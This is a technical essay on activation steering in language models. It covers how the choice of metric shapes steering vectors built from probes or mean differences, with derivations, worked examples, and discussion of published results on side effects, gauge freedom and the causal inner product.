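# Choosing a metric for activation steering: when it changes what the intervention does

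## Steering vectors, probes and unintended changes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without altering its weights. While the model runs, a program adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the values the model has computed internally, and the model continues from the new values. This requires almost no extra computation. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, to shift the sentiment of their text and to make them refuse more or less often.

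A steering vector meant to change one thing often changes others too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Part of the explanation may be the choice of metric, the rule that assigns a size to each change in the model's internal values. Computing a steering vector, or measuring how big a change it makes, requires a metric. The usual choice is ordinary straight-line distance, often without comment, and that distance may not match how much the model's output changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, attribute much of the method's brittleness to this unstated choice.

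### From activations to token probabilities

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens at each token's position as a residual stream: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

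h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

The vector h_ℓ is the activation for that token at that layer. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. No single entry has a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason researchers look for concepts in directions, which combine many entries, rather than in individual entries.

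At the top of the stack the model rescales the last activation (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Let λ stand for the vector that goes into this multiplication and w_y for the row of token y. The product w_y·λ is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

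p(y) = exp(w_y·λ) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′·λ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

### The steering operation and where the vector comes from

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Whoever applies it also picks a layer and the token positions at which to add it. Because the stream is a sum, the addition persists unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer takes it in as part of its input. What reaches the softmax is therefore αv plus everything the remaining layers do in response to it.

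The quickest way to get a steering vector v is from two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the result by a coefficient and added it to the activations while the model processed a new prompt. With a vector made the same way from "weddings" and a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in over 90% of its completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. They were already concerned with side effects and wanted to preserve performance on everything else.

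Two prompts differ in more than the property of interest, though. "Love" and "Hate" are also different words, with different spellings and different typical neighbours, and all of that goes into the subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer, and the activations come from the position of that letter:

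v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)]

This is the mean difference. When the examples are not paired, the equivalent calculation is the average of the positive group minus the average of the negative group.

Contrastive activation addition works better for some behaviors than others. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for "survival instinct" with α = 1 raised the average probability of the matching answers from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. Adding the vector for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, only changed the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. Panickssery and colleagues couldn't simply use a stronger intervention, because larger multipliers made the model's open-ended text worse.

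The remaining common source is a probe. A probe is a linear function that estimates from an activation whether a concept is present. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write it in the standard form of logistic regression,

P(concept present) = σ(β·λ + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They probe the final vector λ, but the same form works at any layer. Training picks the weights β and the offset b that best separate labelled examples, and one can then simply use β as v. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets the two recipes side by side: from the same 50 positive and 50 negative samples, one can take the difference of the averages or train a classifier and keep its weights. The two vectors generally point in different directions. Other recipes exist, such as taking the first principal component of many difference vectors,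 which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists among the common methods.

Using β this way makes the same vector both a probe and a steering vector. A probe computes a single score from an activation without changing it, while a steering vector changes the activation. In a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) treated measuring a concept and intervening on it as separate notions that researchers tend to conflate, with no obvious reason in advance why they should agree.

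### Length, angle and spread

The inner product of two vectors, u·v, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The covariance matrix Σ of a set of activations gives, for each pair of entries, how strongly they vary together. For a vector u of length 1, uᵀΣu is the variance of the activations along u.

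People routinely apply these definitions, which use the ordinary inner product, to activations. They do carry some information. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two groups of examples. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering. The ratio can help predict when a vector is likely to work on its target, but they did not measure what else the vector changed. Veitch raised the more basic question of which inner product suits these spaces. A cosine presupposes one, and the right choice is not at all clear.

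### Measuring an unintended change

To compare a model's predictions before and after steering, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution p and a new one q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

in units called nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally gives a different number.

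A KL divergence over the whole vocabulary combines intended and unintended changes in one number. To measure off-target changes, meaning any change in output or behaviour other than the intended one, researchers have to choose where to look. Wang and colleagues look within a single prediction. They exclude the tokens that express the concept, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use other text instead, averaging the KL divergence of next-token predictions over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, define a control set of inputs that are unrelated to the behaviour and on which the model should act as it did before. A vector could do well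 on one of these measures and badly on another.

Comparisons between steering vectors are hard to interpret when the vectors are applied at different strengths. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers by changing the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They tried both probe weights and mean differences as directions, tuning the strength separately for each. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the unsteered model got 30.5%, compared with 34.8% using probe weights and 42.3% using mean differences. But the mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much more, with a KL divergence from the unsteered model of 0.27 nats, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether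 the mean difference scored higher because it is a better direction or because the intervention was stronger.

A matched comparison removes this ambiguity by holding one of the two quantities fixed. Wang and colleagues fix the intended effect by requiring every method to bring the concept's probability to the same level, such as 0.7, and then compare the off-target KL divergence. Sadeghi and Becker adjust each direction until it causes the same KL divergence on neutral text, and then compare how far the target behaviour has moved. However, the first design counts a case only if both methods reach the required level, so it excludes failures. In the second, as Sadeghi and Becker note, equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

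### Four tokens, two interventions

Park and colleagues use the prompt "He is my" to explain what an ideal intervention would do. If the aim is to turn male into female, probability should move from "father" to "mother", while a word like "friend", which has no male or female version, should keep what it had. Suppose that only four continuations are possible and that two different steering vectors give these results:

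| Next token | Before | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| friend | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| boss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both vectors raise mother's share of the father/mother pair from 0.2 to 0.8, so the comparison is already matched on the intended effect.

Now drop "father" and "mother" and rescale the rest. Before steering, "friend" and "boss" stand at 0.6 and 0.4. The first vector leaves them there, and the off-target KL divergence is 0. The second takes them to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives

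0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats

The difference would have been much less clear in the KL divergence over all four tokens, because most of that divergence comes from the change both vectors were supposed to make. It is about 0.42 nats for the first vector and 0.57 for the second.

The calculation follows the measure of Wang and colleagues. Park and colleagues instead keep the father/mother pair in the distribution as a single item with the combined probability of both words. Under their measure the first vector still scores 0 and the second scores about 0.16. The two measures can disagree more, as with a third vector that gives 0.02, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.36. Mother's share of the pair is again 0.8, and "friend" and "boss" keep their ratio of three to two, so the rescaled distribution is unchanged. The first measure therefore gives 0, even though the model is now much less likely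 to mention a parent, with the pair's combined probability down from a half to a tenth. Counting the pair as one item gives a KL divergence of about 0.51 nats.

Unwanted shifts like these also happen in real models. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs toward third-person forms ("maintain" to "maintains") by adding the probe vector directly to λ. Along the way, a good deal of probability moved to the unrelated token "to".

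The first two vectors both widen the logit gap between "mother" and "father" by ln 16, about 2.77. The first changes nothing else, while the second also widens the gap between "friend" and "boss" by ln 6, about 1.79. If the steering is applied to λ itself, a displacement d changes the gap between "mother" and "father" by exactly (w_mother − w_father)·d. Requiring a particular gap therefore puts one linear condition on d. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, that leaves 4,095 dimensions in which d can vary without changing the father/mother result, and most of those variations affect the other words. A real vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, far more than d has entries, so there may be no d that leaves every other word unchanged. Some displacements come much closer than others, and the problem is to find what about the choice of v produces the second column of results instead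 of the first.

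## Why turning a probe into a steering vector requires a metric

A probe alone doesn't determine a steering vector. Let q be the weights of a probe at the layer where we steer. Adding a displacement d to the activation changes the probe's score by the inner product qᵀd, so to change the score by ρ, d only has to satisfy qᵀd = ρ. A suitable multiple of q satisfies this condition, but the effect of adding it depends on the coordinates we use for the activation, because a probe and a displacement are different kinds of object even though q and d are lists of the same length.

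### Probes and displacements under a change of coordinates

A walk on a map, for example, is a displacement in kilometres, while the slope of the ground is a rate in metres of height per kilometre walked. Measuring the walking distance in metres instead multiplies the numbers for the walk by 1,000 and divides the numbers for the slope by 1,000, so their product, the height gained, stays the same. But adding the slope to the walker's position would lead to a different place depending on the units.

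The same happens with activations. Suppose we write every activation as h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix that might stretch some entries, rotate the space or do both. Averages change in the same way, so a mean difference Δμ becomes AΔμ. A probe has to keep giving the same score to the same activation, which requires

q′ᵀAh = qᵀh for every h, and therefore q′ = A⁻ᵀq

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. Mathematicians call an object that transforms like Δμ a vector and one that transforms like q a covector.

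Suppose we steer in the new coordinates and convert the result back with A⁻¹. The mean difference gives A⁻¹AΔμ = Δμ, so the intervention is unchanged. The probe gives A⁻¹A⁻ᵀq = (AᵀA)⁻¹q, which generally points in a different direction from q. For example, if q = (1, 1) and A multiplies the second entry by 10, then q′ = (1, 0.1), and adding q′ to h′ is equivalent to adding (1, 0.01) to h. Steering with the probe in the original coordinates changes both entries of h equally, but steering with it in the new coordinates barely changes the second, even though the probe's scores are the same in both.

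Park and colleagues call the usual practice of adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch" that disappears only when the geometry is Euclidean. Their method, dual steering, avoids the mismatch by adding the probe to a different representation of the model's prediction.

Changes of coordinates are routine because many people standardise activations before training a probe. They subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation s_i, so that entries with large values don't dominate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, does this and then follows the A⁻ᵀ rule, dividing each weight w_i by s_i to get a probe with identical scores on raw activations. Converting a displacement to raw coordinates instead requires multiplying each entry by s_i. Someone who wants to steer with the weights of such a probe could therefore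 add w_i/s_i, w_i or w_i·s_i to the raw activation, and could reasonably call any of the three "the probe direction".

The rule q′ = A⁻ᵀq describes the same probe in two coordinate systems. A probe retrained in the new coordinates would follow this rule only if training did not penalize large weights. Logistic regression usually penalizes the Euclidean length of the weights, so the choice of coordinates also affects which probe training produces.

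The mean difference avoids all of this, but it doesn't always steer better. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared it with logistic-regression weights fitted on standardised activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rescaled each direction so that one unit of strength covered the gap between the average activations of the two classes, which equalises the size of the step without changing its direction. Mean differences steered better for deception and for awareness of high stakes, while logistic regression steered better for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data.

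### The constrained minimum

To choose among the displacements that satisfy qᵀd = ρ, we can look for the cheapest. A metric M supplies the cost, ½dᵀMd. Assume for now that M is positive definite, so every displacement other than zero costs something. The method of Lagrange multipliers combines the cost and the condition in one expression,

L(d, ν) = ½dᵀMd − ν(qᵀd − ρ)

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives Md = νq, or d = νM⁻¹q. Putting this into the condition gives ν = ρ/(qᵀM⁻¹q), and so

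d = ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

The cost is convex, so this d minimizes it, and the minimum cost is ρ²/(2qᵀM⁻¹q). The matrix M⁻¹ sets the direction and the fraction sets the length. Multiplying M by a positive constant doesn't change d. If M is the identity, d is a multiple of q, so adding a probe directly is the best choice when Euclidean length is the right measure of cost. Wang and colleagues use the same rule and call the choice of M "the entire question."

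The rule also removes the dependence on coordinates, provided that M changes with them. A displacement should have the same length in both systems, which requires M′ = A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. Then M′⁻¹q′ = AM⁻¹AᵀA⁻ᵀq = AM⁻¹q, which is how a displacement should transform. Adding a probe directly is a problem because it uses the identity matrix in every coordinate system. Adding q′ to h′ therefore amounts to choosing M = AᵀA in the original coordinates. The three ways of steering with a standardised probe also correspond to three metrics. On raw activations, adding w_i/s_i corresponds to the identity, adding w_i to a diagonal matrix with entries 1/s_i, and adding w_i·s_i to a diagonal matrix with entries 1/s_i².

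Some metrics assign zero length to certain nonzero displacements. M is then singular, so M⁻¹ doesn't exist. If q lies in the range of M (the set of vectors that M can produce), the minimisation still has a solution, and may have many. Wang and colleagues show that the solutions differ by vectors k with Mk = 0 and qᵀk = 0, and they choose the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. If q lies outside the range, some k has Mk = 0 but qᵀk ≠ 0. Moving along k then raises the probe's score without adding length under M, so the minimisation no longer picks out a sensible step.

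The usual remedy is damping, which replaces M with M + αI. This brings back a little of the Euclidean metric, so the intervention again depends somewhat on the coordinates. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed α, multiplying all activations by a constant changes the intervention. Setting α in proportion to the metric's median eigenvalue fixes this, but not when different entries are multiplied by different factors.

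Computing a mean difference takes no metric, but whether it is an efficient way to move the concept depends on how one measures the size of a step. For any d with qᵀd > 0, some positive definite M makes d the direction of the shortest step that produces a given change in the probe's output. With a probe from linear discriminant analysis, for example, the inverse covariance matrix is one such M for the mean difference.

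### The price of a proxy metric

Let G be the metric for the change that one actually wants to keep small, and M the proxy that takes its place in the rule. Under G, the step from the proxy costs ½ρ²(qᵀM⁻¹GM⁻¹q)/(qᵀM⁻¹q)². The best possible step costs ½ρ²/(qᵀG⁻¹q). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the price of the proxy:

price = (qᵀM⁻¹GM⁻¹q)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀM⁻¹q)²

The ratio of the change the proxy causes to the change necessary to reach the target ρ doesn't depend on the size of ρ. A ratio of 1 means the proxy causes no more change than necessary, and a ratio of 2 means it causes twice as much.

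Suppose that there are only two entries, that a step along the second costs 100 times as much as an equal step along the first, so G = diag(1, 100), and that the probe weighs both equally, q = (1, 1). With ρ = 1, four choices of metric give these results:

| Metric in the rule | Displacement d | True cost dᵀGd | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 100), the true one | (0.990, 0.0099) | 0.99 | 1 |
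| diag(1, 10) | (0.909, 0.0909) | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| identity (Euclidean) | (0.5, 0.5) | 25.25 | 25.5 |
| diag(100, 1) | (0.0099, 0.990) | 98.0 | 99 |

All four displacements raise the probe's score by exactly 1, but they differ in squared length under diag(1, 100). The Euclidean metric changes both entries equally, which makes the squared length 25.5 times the minimum. Using diag(1, 10), which underestimates the difference between the entries by a factor of ten, still removes most of the excess. Using diag(100, 1), which swaps the two weights, makes the squared length almost four times the Euclidean result, so a non-Euclidean metric can be worse than no correction at all.

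If the probe is instead q = (1, 0), every metric in the table gives the displacement (1, 0), which has size 1 under each of them. The proxies still have the same errors in the second entry, but those errors no longer affect the displacement or its size.

The general condition follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Here it gives (qᵀd)² ≤ (dᵀGd)(qᵀG⁻¹q) for any displacement d, with equality only when d is parallel to G⁻¹q. A proxy M is therefore harmless exactly when M⁻¹q is parallel to G⁻¹q, even if M is badly wrong in all other respects. For the Euclidean metric, this means that q is an eigenvector of G, a direction that G stretches without turning.

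The same inequality applies to any steering vector d with qᵀd > 0, including a mean difference. Replacing M⁻¹q with d in the formula gives the ratio of d's squared length under the metric G to that of the best step, when both are scaled to change the probe's output by the same amount. This ratio equals 1/cos²θ, where θ is the angle between d and the best step under G. In the example, the angle between the Euclidean step and the best step is 44 degrees under the Euclidean metric but 79 degrees under G.

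How bad can the Euclidean metric get? Let κ be the condition number of G, its largest eigenvalue L divided by its smallest, m. Write p_i for the share of the squared length of q along the i-th eigenvector, and λ_i for that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The price becomes

(Σ p_i λ_i)(Σ p_i/λ_i)

The curve 1/λ lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints at m and L, so 1/λ_i ≤ (m + L − λ_i)/(mL). If a stands for Σ p_i λ_i, the price is at most a(m + L − a)/(mL). This is largest when a is halfway between m and L, which gives the Kantorovich bound:

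price ≤ (κ + 1)² / (4κ)

For κ = 100 the bound is 25.5, so the probe (1, 1) is the worst case for that G. To reach the bound, q must have half its squared length along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue and half along the one with the smallest. For another proxy M, the same formula holds with κ replaced by the condition number of M^(−1/2)GM^(−1/2), which measures how far G is from being a multiple of M. The bound is 3.0 for M = diag(1, 10) and about 2,500 for M = diag(100, 1).

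The bound is very large in real models. Wang and colleagues measured how steps at different layers of GPT-2 Small change the final prediction and found median condition numbers κ between 4.9 × 10⁷ and 9.5 × 10⁷. For large κ the bound is roughly κ/4, so the worst case is above ten million. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, where they computed only the 50 or so directions with the most effect, κ was about 12,000, which gives a bound of about 3,000.

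We can learn little about a typical probe from these ceilings. Wang and colleagues also built small artificial softmax models in which they could compute the exact minimum. Across 900 cases, the Euclidean step caused a median of 1.8 times as much KL divergence as the step computed with the true metric, and the middle half of cases ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5 times. The ratio tended to rise with the condition number (rank correlation 0.50). An uneven metric makes excess KL divergence possible, and how much occurs depends on the direction of q.

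### Does the network determine its own coordinates?

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) argues against the Euclidean metric on the grounds that a network's function doesn't determine the coordinates of its activations. If the next layer computes Wh, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ for any invertible D, and the product stays the same. Physicists call this freedom to change the description without changing anything observable "gauge freedom". An ordinary inner product in the new coordinates equals uᵀDᵀDv in the old ones, so lengths and cosines change.

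Cain tried this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The outputs stayed the same to within 0.000015, while the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Each vector kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a small image-recognition network, the cosine changed by 0.05 on average, and the loss of neighbours was similar.

Transformers allow much less freedom to change coordinates in the residual stream, because every layer normalises the activation before using it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay in place, one can generally only reorder the entries and flip their signs. Moving the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices allows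 any rotation or reflection, and *ARO* (2026) gives the matching changes to the weights. For the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) considers the rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed.

All these coordinate changes satisfy AᵀA = I, so they preserve every length and cosine. A⁻ᵀ also equals A, so a probe and a displacement transform in the same way. Adding a probe to the residual stream is therefore the same intervention in every coordinate system that the architecture allows. Gauge freedom in this strict sense doesn't show that Euclidean cosines in the stream are arbitrary.

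Li and colleagues, however, steered inside attention heads. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* finds that the vectors inside a head can undergo any invertible change, separately in each layer, as long as the neighbouring matrices compensate. Two copies of a model could therefore compute exactly the same function with different coordinates inside their heads. Adding the mean difference would then have the same effect in both copies, but adding the probe directly could have a different effect in each.

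A looser form of the argument requires only that some network with other coordinates computes the same function. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes one in which the stream has a different scale at every layer. Its architecture differs from a standard transformer's because it needs an extra multiplication on the path that carries the stream past each layer. It still shows that the function alone doesn't fix the relative lengths of activations at different layers. It is weaker evidence about a particular trained model, in which RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean length at every layer.

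The case for another metric doesn't depend on gauge freedom, however. A model can divide by the Euclidean length of an activation and still respond 100 times more strongly to a step in one direction than in another. The factor of 25.5 in the example would be the same even if the coordinates were not arbitrary.

### Different displacements with the same effect

Gauge freedom is easy to confuse with another reason a steering vector might not be unique. A change of coordinates gives one displacement two descriptions, v and Av, and the weights have to change as well. But two different displacements in the same model and coordinate system may also have the same effect, because the difference between them doesn't affect the output.

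Venkatesh and Kurapath present both separately in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). Their main argument concerns ignored directions. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the first-order change in the logits for a small change in the activation. If Jk = 0, then J(v + k) = Jv, so v and v + k have the same effect to first order. The same holds for any multiple of k, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v in this sense. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a vector's success at steering doesn't show that it represents the concept.

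The algebra holds for a single prompt, but J depends on the prompt, and people use one steering vector on many. For v and v + k to be interchangeable across those prompts, J has to send k to zero, or nearly to zero, on all of them. Individual prompts do have directions along which a step has very little effect. In layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the condition number reported by Wang and colleagues implies that a step along the direction with the least effect has about a hundred-millionth the effect of an equal step along the direction with the most. That doesn't tell us whether the same directions have little effect on every prompt.

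Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added random vectors at right angles to v and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores hardly changed, with average standardised differences of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. But a vector at right angles to v can still affect the output, and their logit measurements suggest that these vectors did. When the added vector was as long as v, it moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself had, whereas a vector with no effect on the output would have moved them by about zero. The vectors in the classifier test had length 1, so the scores may have stayed similar partly because the additions were small.

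Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the number of ignored directions has a similar weakness. They based it on the covariance of activations, which in Llama varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But the model might still respond to a push along a direction in which its activations rarely vary. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that these low-variance directions are the same as the ones the model ignores.

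A less radical explanation fits their experiments better, which is that two displacements can have the same effect on the target but different effects on everything else. This happens when they differ by a vector k with qᵀk = 0 but Gk ≠ 0. For example, the four displacements in the table above all raise the probe's score by 1, at costs from 0.99 to 98. A formality classifier would not detect the difference between the resulting texts. The choice would be arbitrary if the vectors were truly equivalent, but these agree only on the target, and a metric is supposed to provide a basis for choosing between them.

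### What cosines between steering vectors show

Researchers often compare two steering vectors by their cosine, but a change of coordinates can alter the cosine without changing either intervention. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the second entry is multiplied by 10, they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. Only parallel vectors have the same cosine in all coordinates, because they remain parallel.

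Tsatsos encountered this problem when comparing models before and after further training. One comparison measured the cosine between the directions for unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and in a version trained on another model's reasoning. After dividing each entry by its standard deviation in the original model, the cosine averaged 0.82 and was stable across eight splits of the data. On raw activations, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 because a few entries with very large values dominated it.

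Comparing directions between layers is even harder. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the cosine between versions of the same steering direction at different layers is about 0.5 when the layers are two apart, but nearly as low as for random vectors when they are eight apart. The study therefore compares methods within each layer and then averages the cosines.

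Even when the coordinates are fixed, a low cosine between two vectors doesn't show that their effects differ, because they may differ only by a vector k that has no effect. If k is perpendicular to v, making k longer brings the cosine between v and v + k as close to zero as we like. If v has a component along k, the cosine can even be negative. Under a metric G with Gk = 0, however, the cosine between v and v + k is exactly 1.

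Vectors with similar effects can have low cosine similarity. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared optimised vectors with mean differences on three models. The cosines between them were at most 0.04 in absolute value, yet both kinds of vector changed behaviour by comparable amounts. Venkatesh and Kurapath found cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 between mean differences and principal components with similar trait scores. We can't tell from either result whether the vectors differ only in ways that don't affect the output or also have different side effects. Similar trait scores are also weak evidence of similar effects unless both vectors clearly changed the trait.

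Two directions with a high cosine can also have very different side effects. With G = diag(1, 100) and q = (1, 1), the best direction is (1, 0.01). The direction (1, 0.2) has a Euclidean cosine of 0.98 with it, and most researchers would call the two nearly identical. But for the same change in the probe's output, (1, 0.2) has 3.5 times the side effect as measured by G, because the small difference lies along the second coordinate, which G weights 100 times as heavily as the first. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with logistic-regression weights and finds average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 in three combinations of model and trait, and 0.80 in the fourth. In the first three, the two methods give nearly the same vector by Euclidean geometry, but the side effects could still differ several-fold.

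## Metrics built from the model's output vocabulary

The unembedding vectors w_y (the rows of W_U) are a natural source for a metric at the last layer because they determine how any change to the final vector λ affects the prediction. Researchers have built metrics from them in two ways. The causal inner product uses one matrix for the whole model, while the Fisher metric weights each token by its current probability.

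### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start with what a steering vector should leave unchanged. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely, whatever the value of the other. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French, so gender and English-to-French are causally separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once.

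Ideally, w_queen − w_king is parallel to w_woman − w_man and to every other difference of the same kind. Let g stand for that shared direction. A step d in λ then changes the logit gap between "queen" and "king" in proportion to g·d. If g₁ is the direction for gender and g₂ the direction for a separable concept, a vector that changes only gender has to satisfy

g₁·d > 0 and g₂·d = 0

and the second condition has to hold for every concept that is separable from gender.

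Adding g₁ itself usually fails. Suppose that λ has only two entries and that four tokens have these unembedding vectors:

king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), King (1, 1), Queen (2, 1)

The direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for capitalisation is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king", but it also raises "King" by 1 relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on capitalisation.

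A causal inner product is an inner product uᵀBv under which any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. If g₁ᵀBg₂ = 0 for every g₂ separable from g₁, then d = Bg₁ meets both conditions. Multiplying a difference of unembedding vectors by B therefore gives a steering vector, and B takes the place of M⁻¹ in the constrained-minimum rule.

Finding B directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch use a statistical assumption instead. If we pick a token at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this should tell us very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They pick from the vocabulary and not from ordinary text because French text might happen to be mostly about men. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counting equally, and let d₁ = Bg₁ and d₂ = Bg₂ be the steering vectors for two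 separable concepts. The assumption is that the scores d₁·w and d₂·w are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so

0 = d₁ᵀCd₂ = g₁ᵀBCBg₂

Now suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as λ has entries. Put their directions, each scaled to length 1 under B, in the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality gives GᵀBG = I, and the assumption makes GᵀBCBG diagonal. Substituting B = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ into the second condition and inverting gives

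GᵀC⁻¹G = D

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. So the concepts are also orthogonal under C⁻¹, which we can compute from the unembedding matrix alone. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing D. They set it to the identity, which makes B equal to C⁻¹.

The free choice of D affects only the length of the steering vector for one of these concepts. The vector must have a zero product with the directions of all the other concepts, and only one direction satisfies this. In the four-token example, C⁻¹(1, 0) is (4, −4), a multiple of the vector (1, −1) found above.

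Steering with C⁻¹g is the same as using C as the metric in the constrained-minimum rule. The rule then minimizes dᵀCd, the variance of w_y·d across the vocabulary, which measures how unevenly the step d shifts the logits. This variance is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. Among all steps that widen the chosen gap by a given amount, the one along C⁻¹g has the smallest variance. The variance weights every token equally, so a rare fragment of computer code counts as much as "the".

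### From "king" to "queen" in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested these ideas on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected pairs of single-token words for 27 concepts, such as male to female, verb to past tense and English to French, with between 4 and 63 pairs per concept. They used the average difference over the pairs as the concept's direction. For every concept but one, the individual differences lined up with the average of the others much better than differences between random words did. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats".

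The steering test used 15 prompts, written by ChatGPT, that LLaMA-2 would most likely continue with "king". It added αC⁻¹g to λ, with α rising from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the probability of "King" relative to "king". The French-to-Spanish vector changed neither ratio much. With the male-to-female vector, "queen" was the most likely token after "Long live the" by α = 0.2. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top two tokens at α = 0.4 were "woman" and "queen".

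These results agree with the algebra, but they cover only two ratios and a few top tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. Park, Choe and Veitch also didn't steer with g itself, so we can't tell from the experiment how much C⁻¹ improved the outcome.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" compares the two inner products on the directions of 27 concepts. Under C⁻¹, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as the ten involving verbs, had larger inner products. The Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which the paper calls surprising. The two differed most clearly on the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the Euclidean inner product and much less under C⁻¹. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not reflect meaning at all, but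 C⁻¹ still did.

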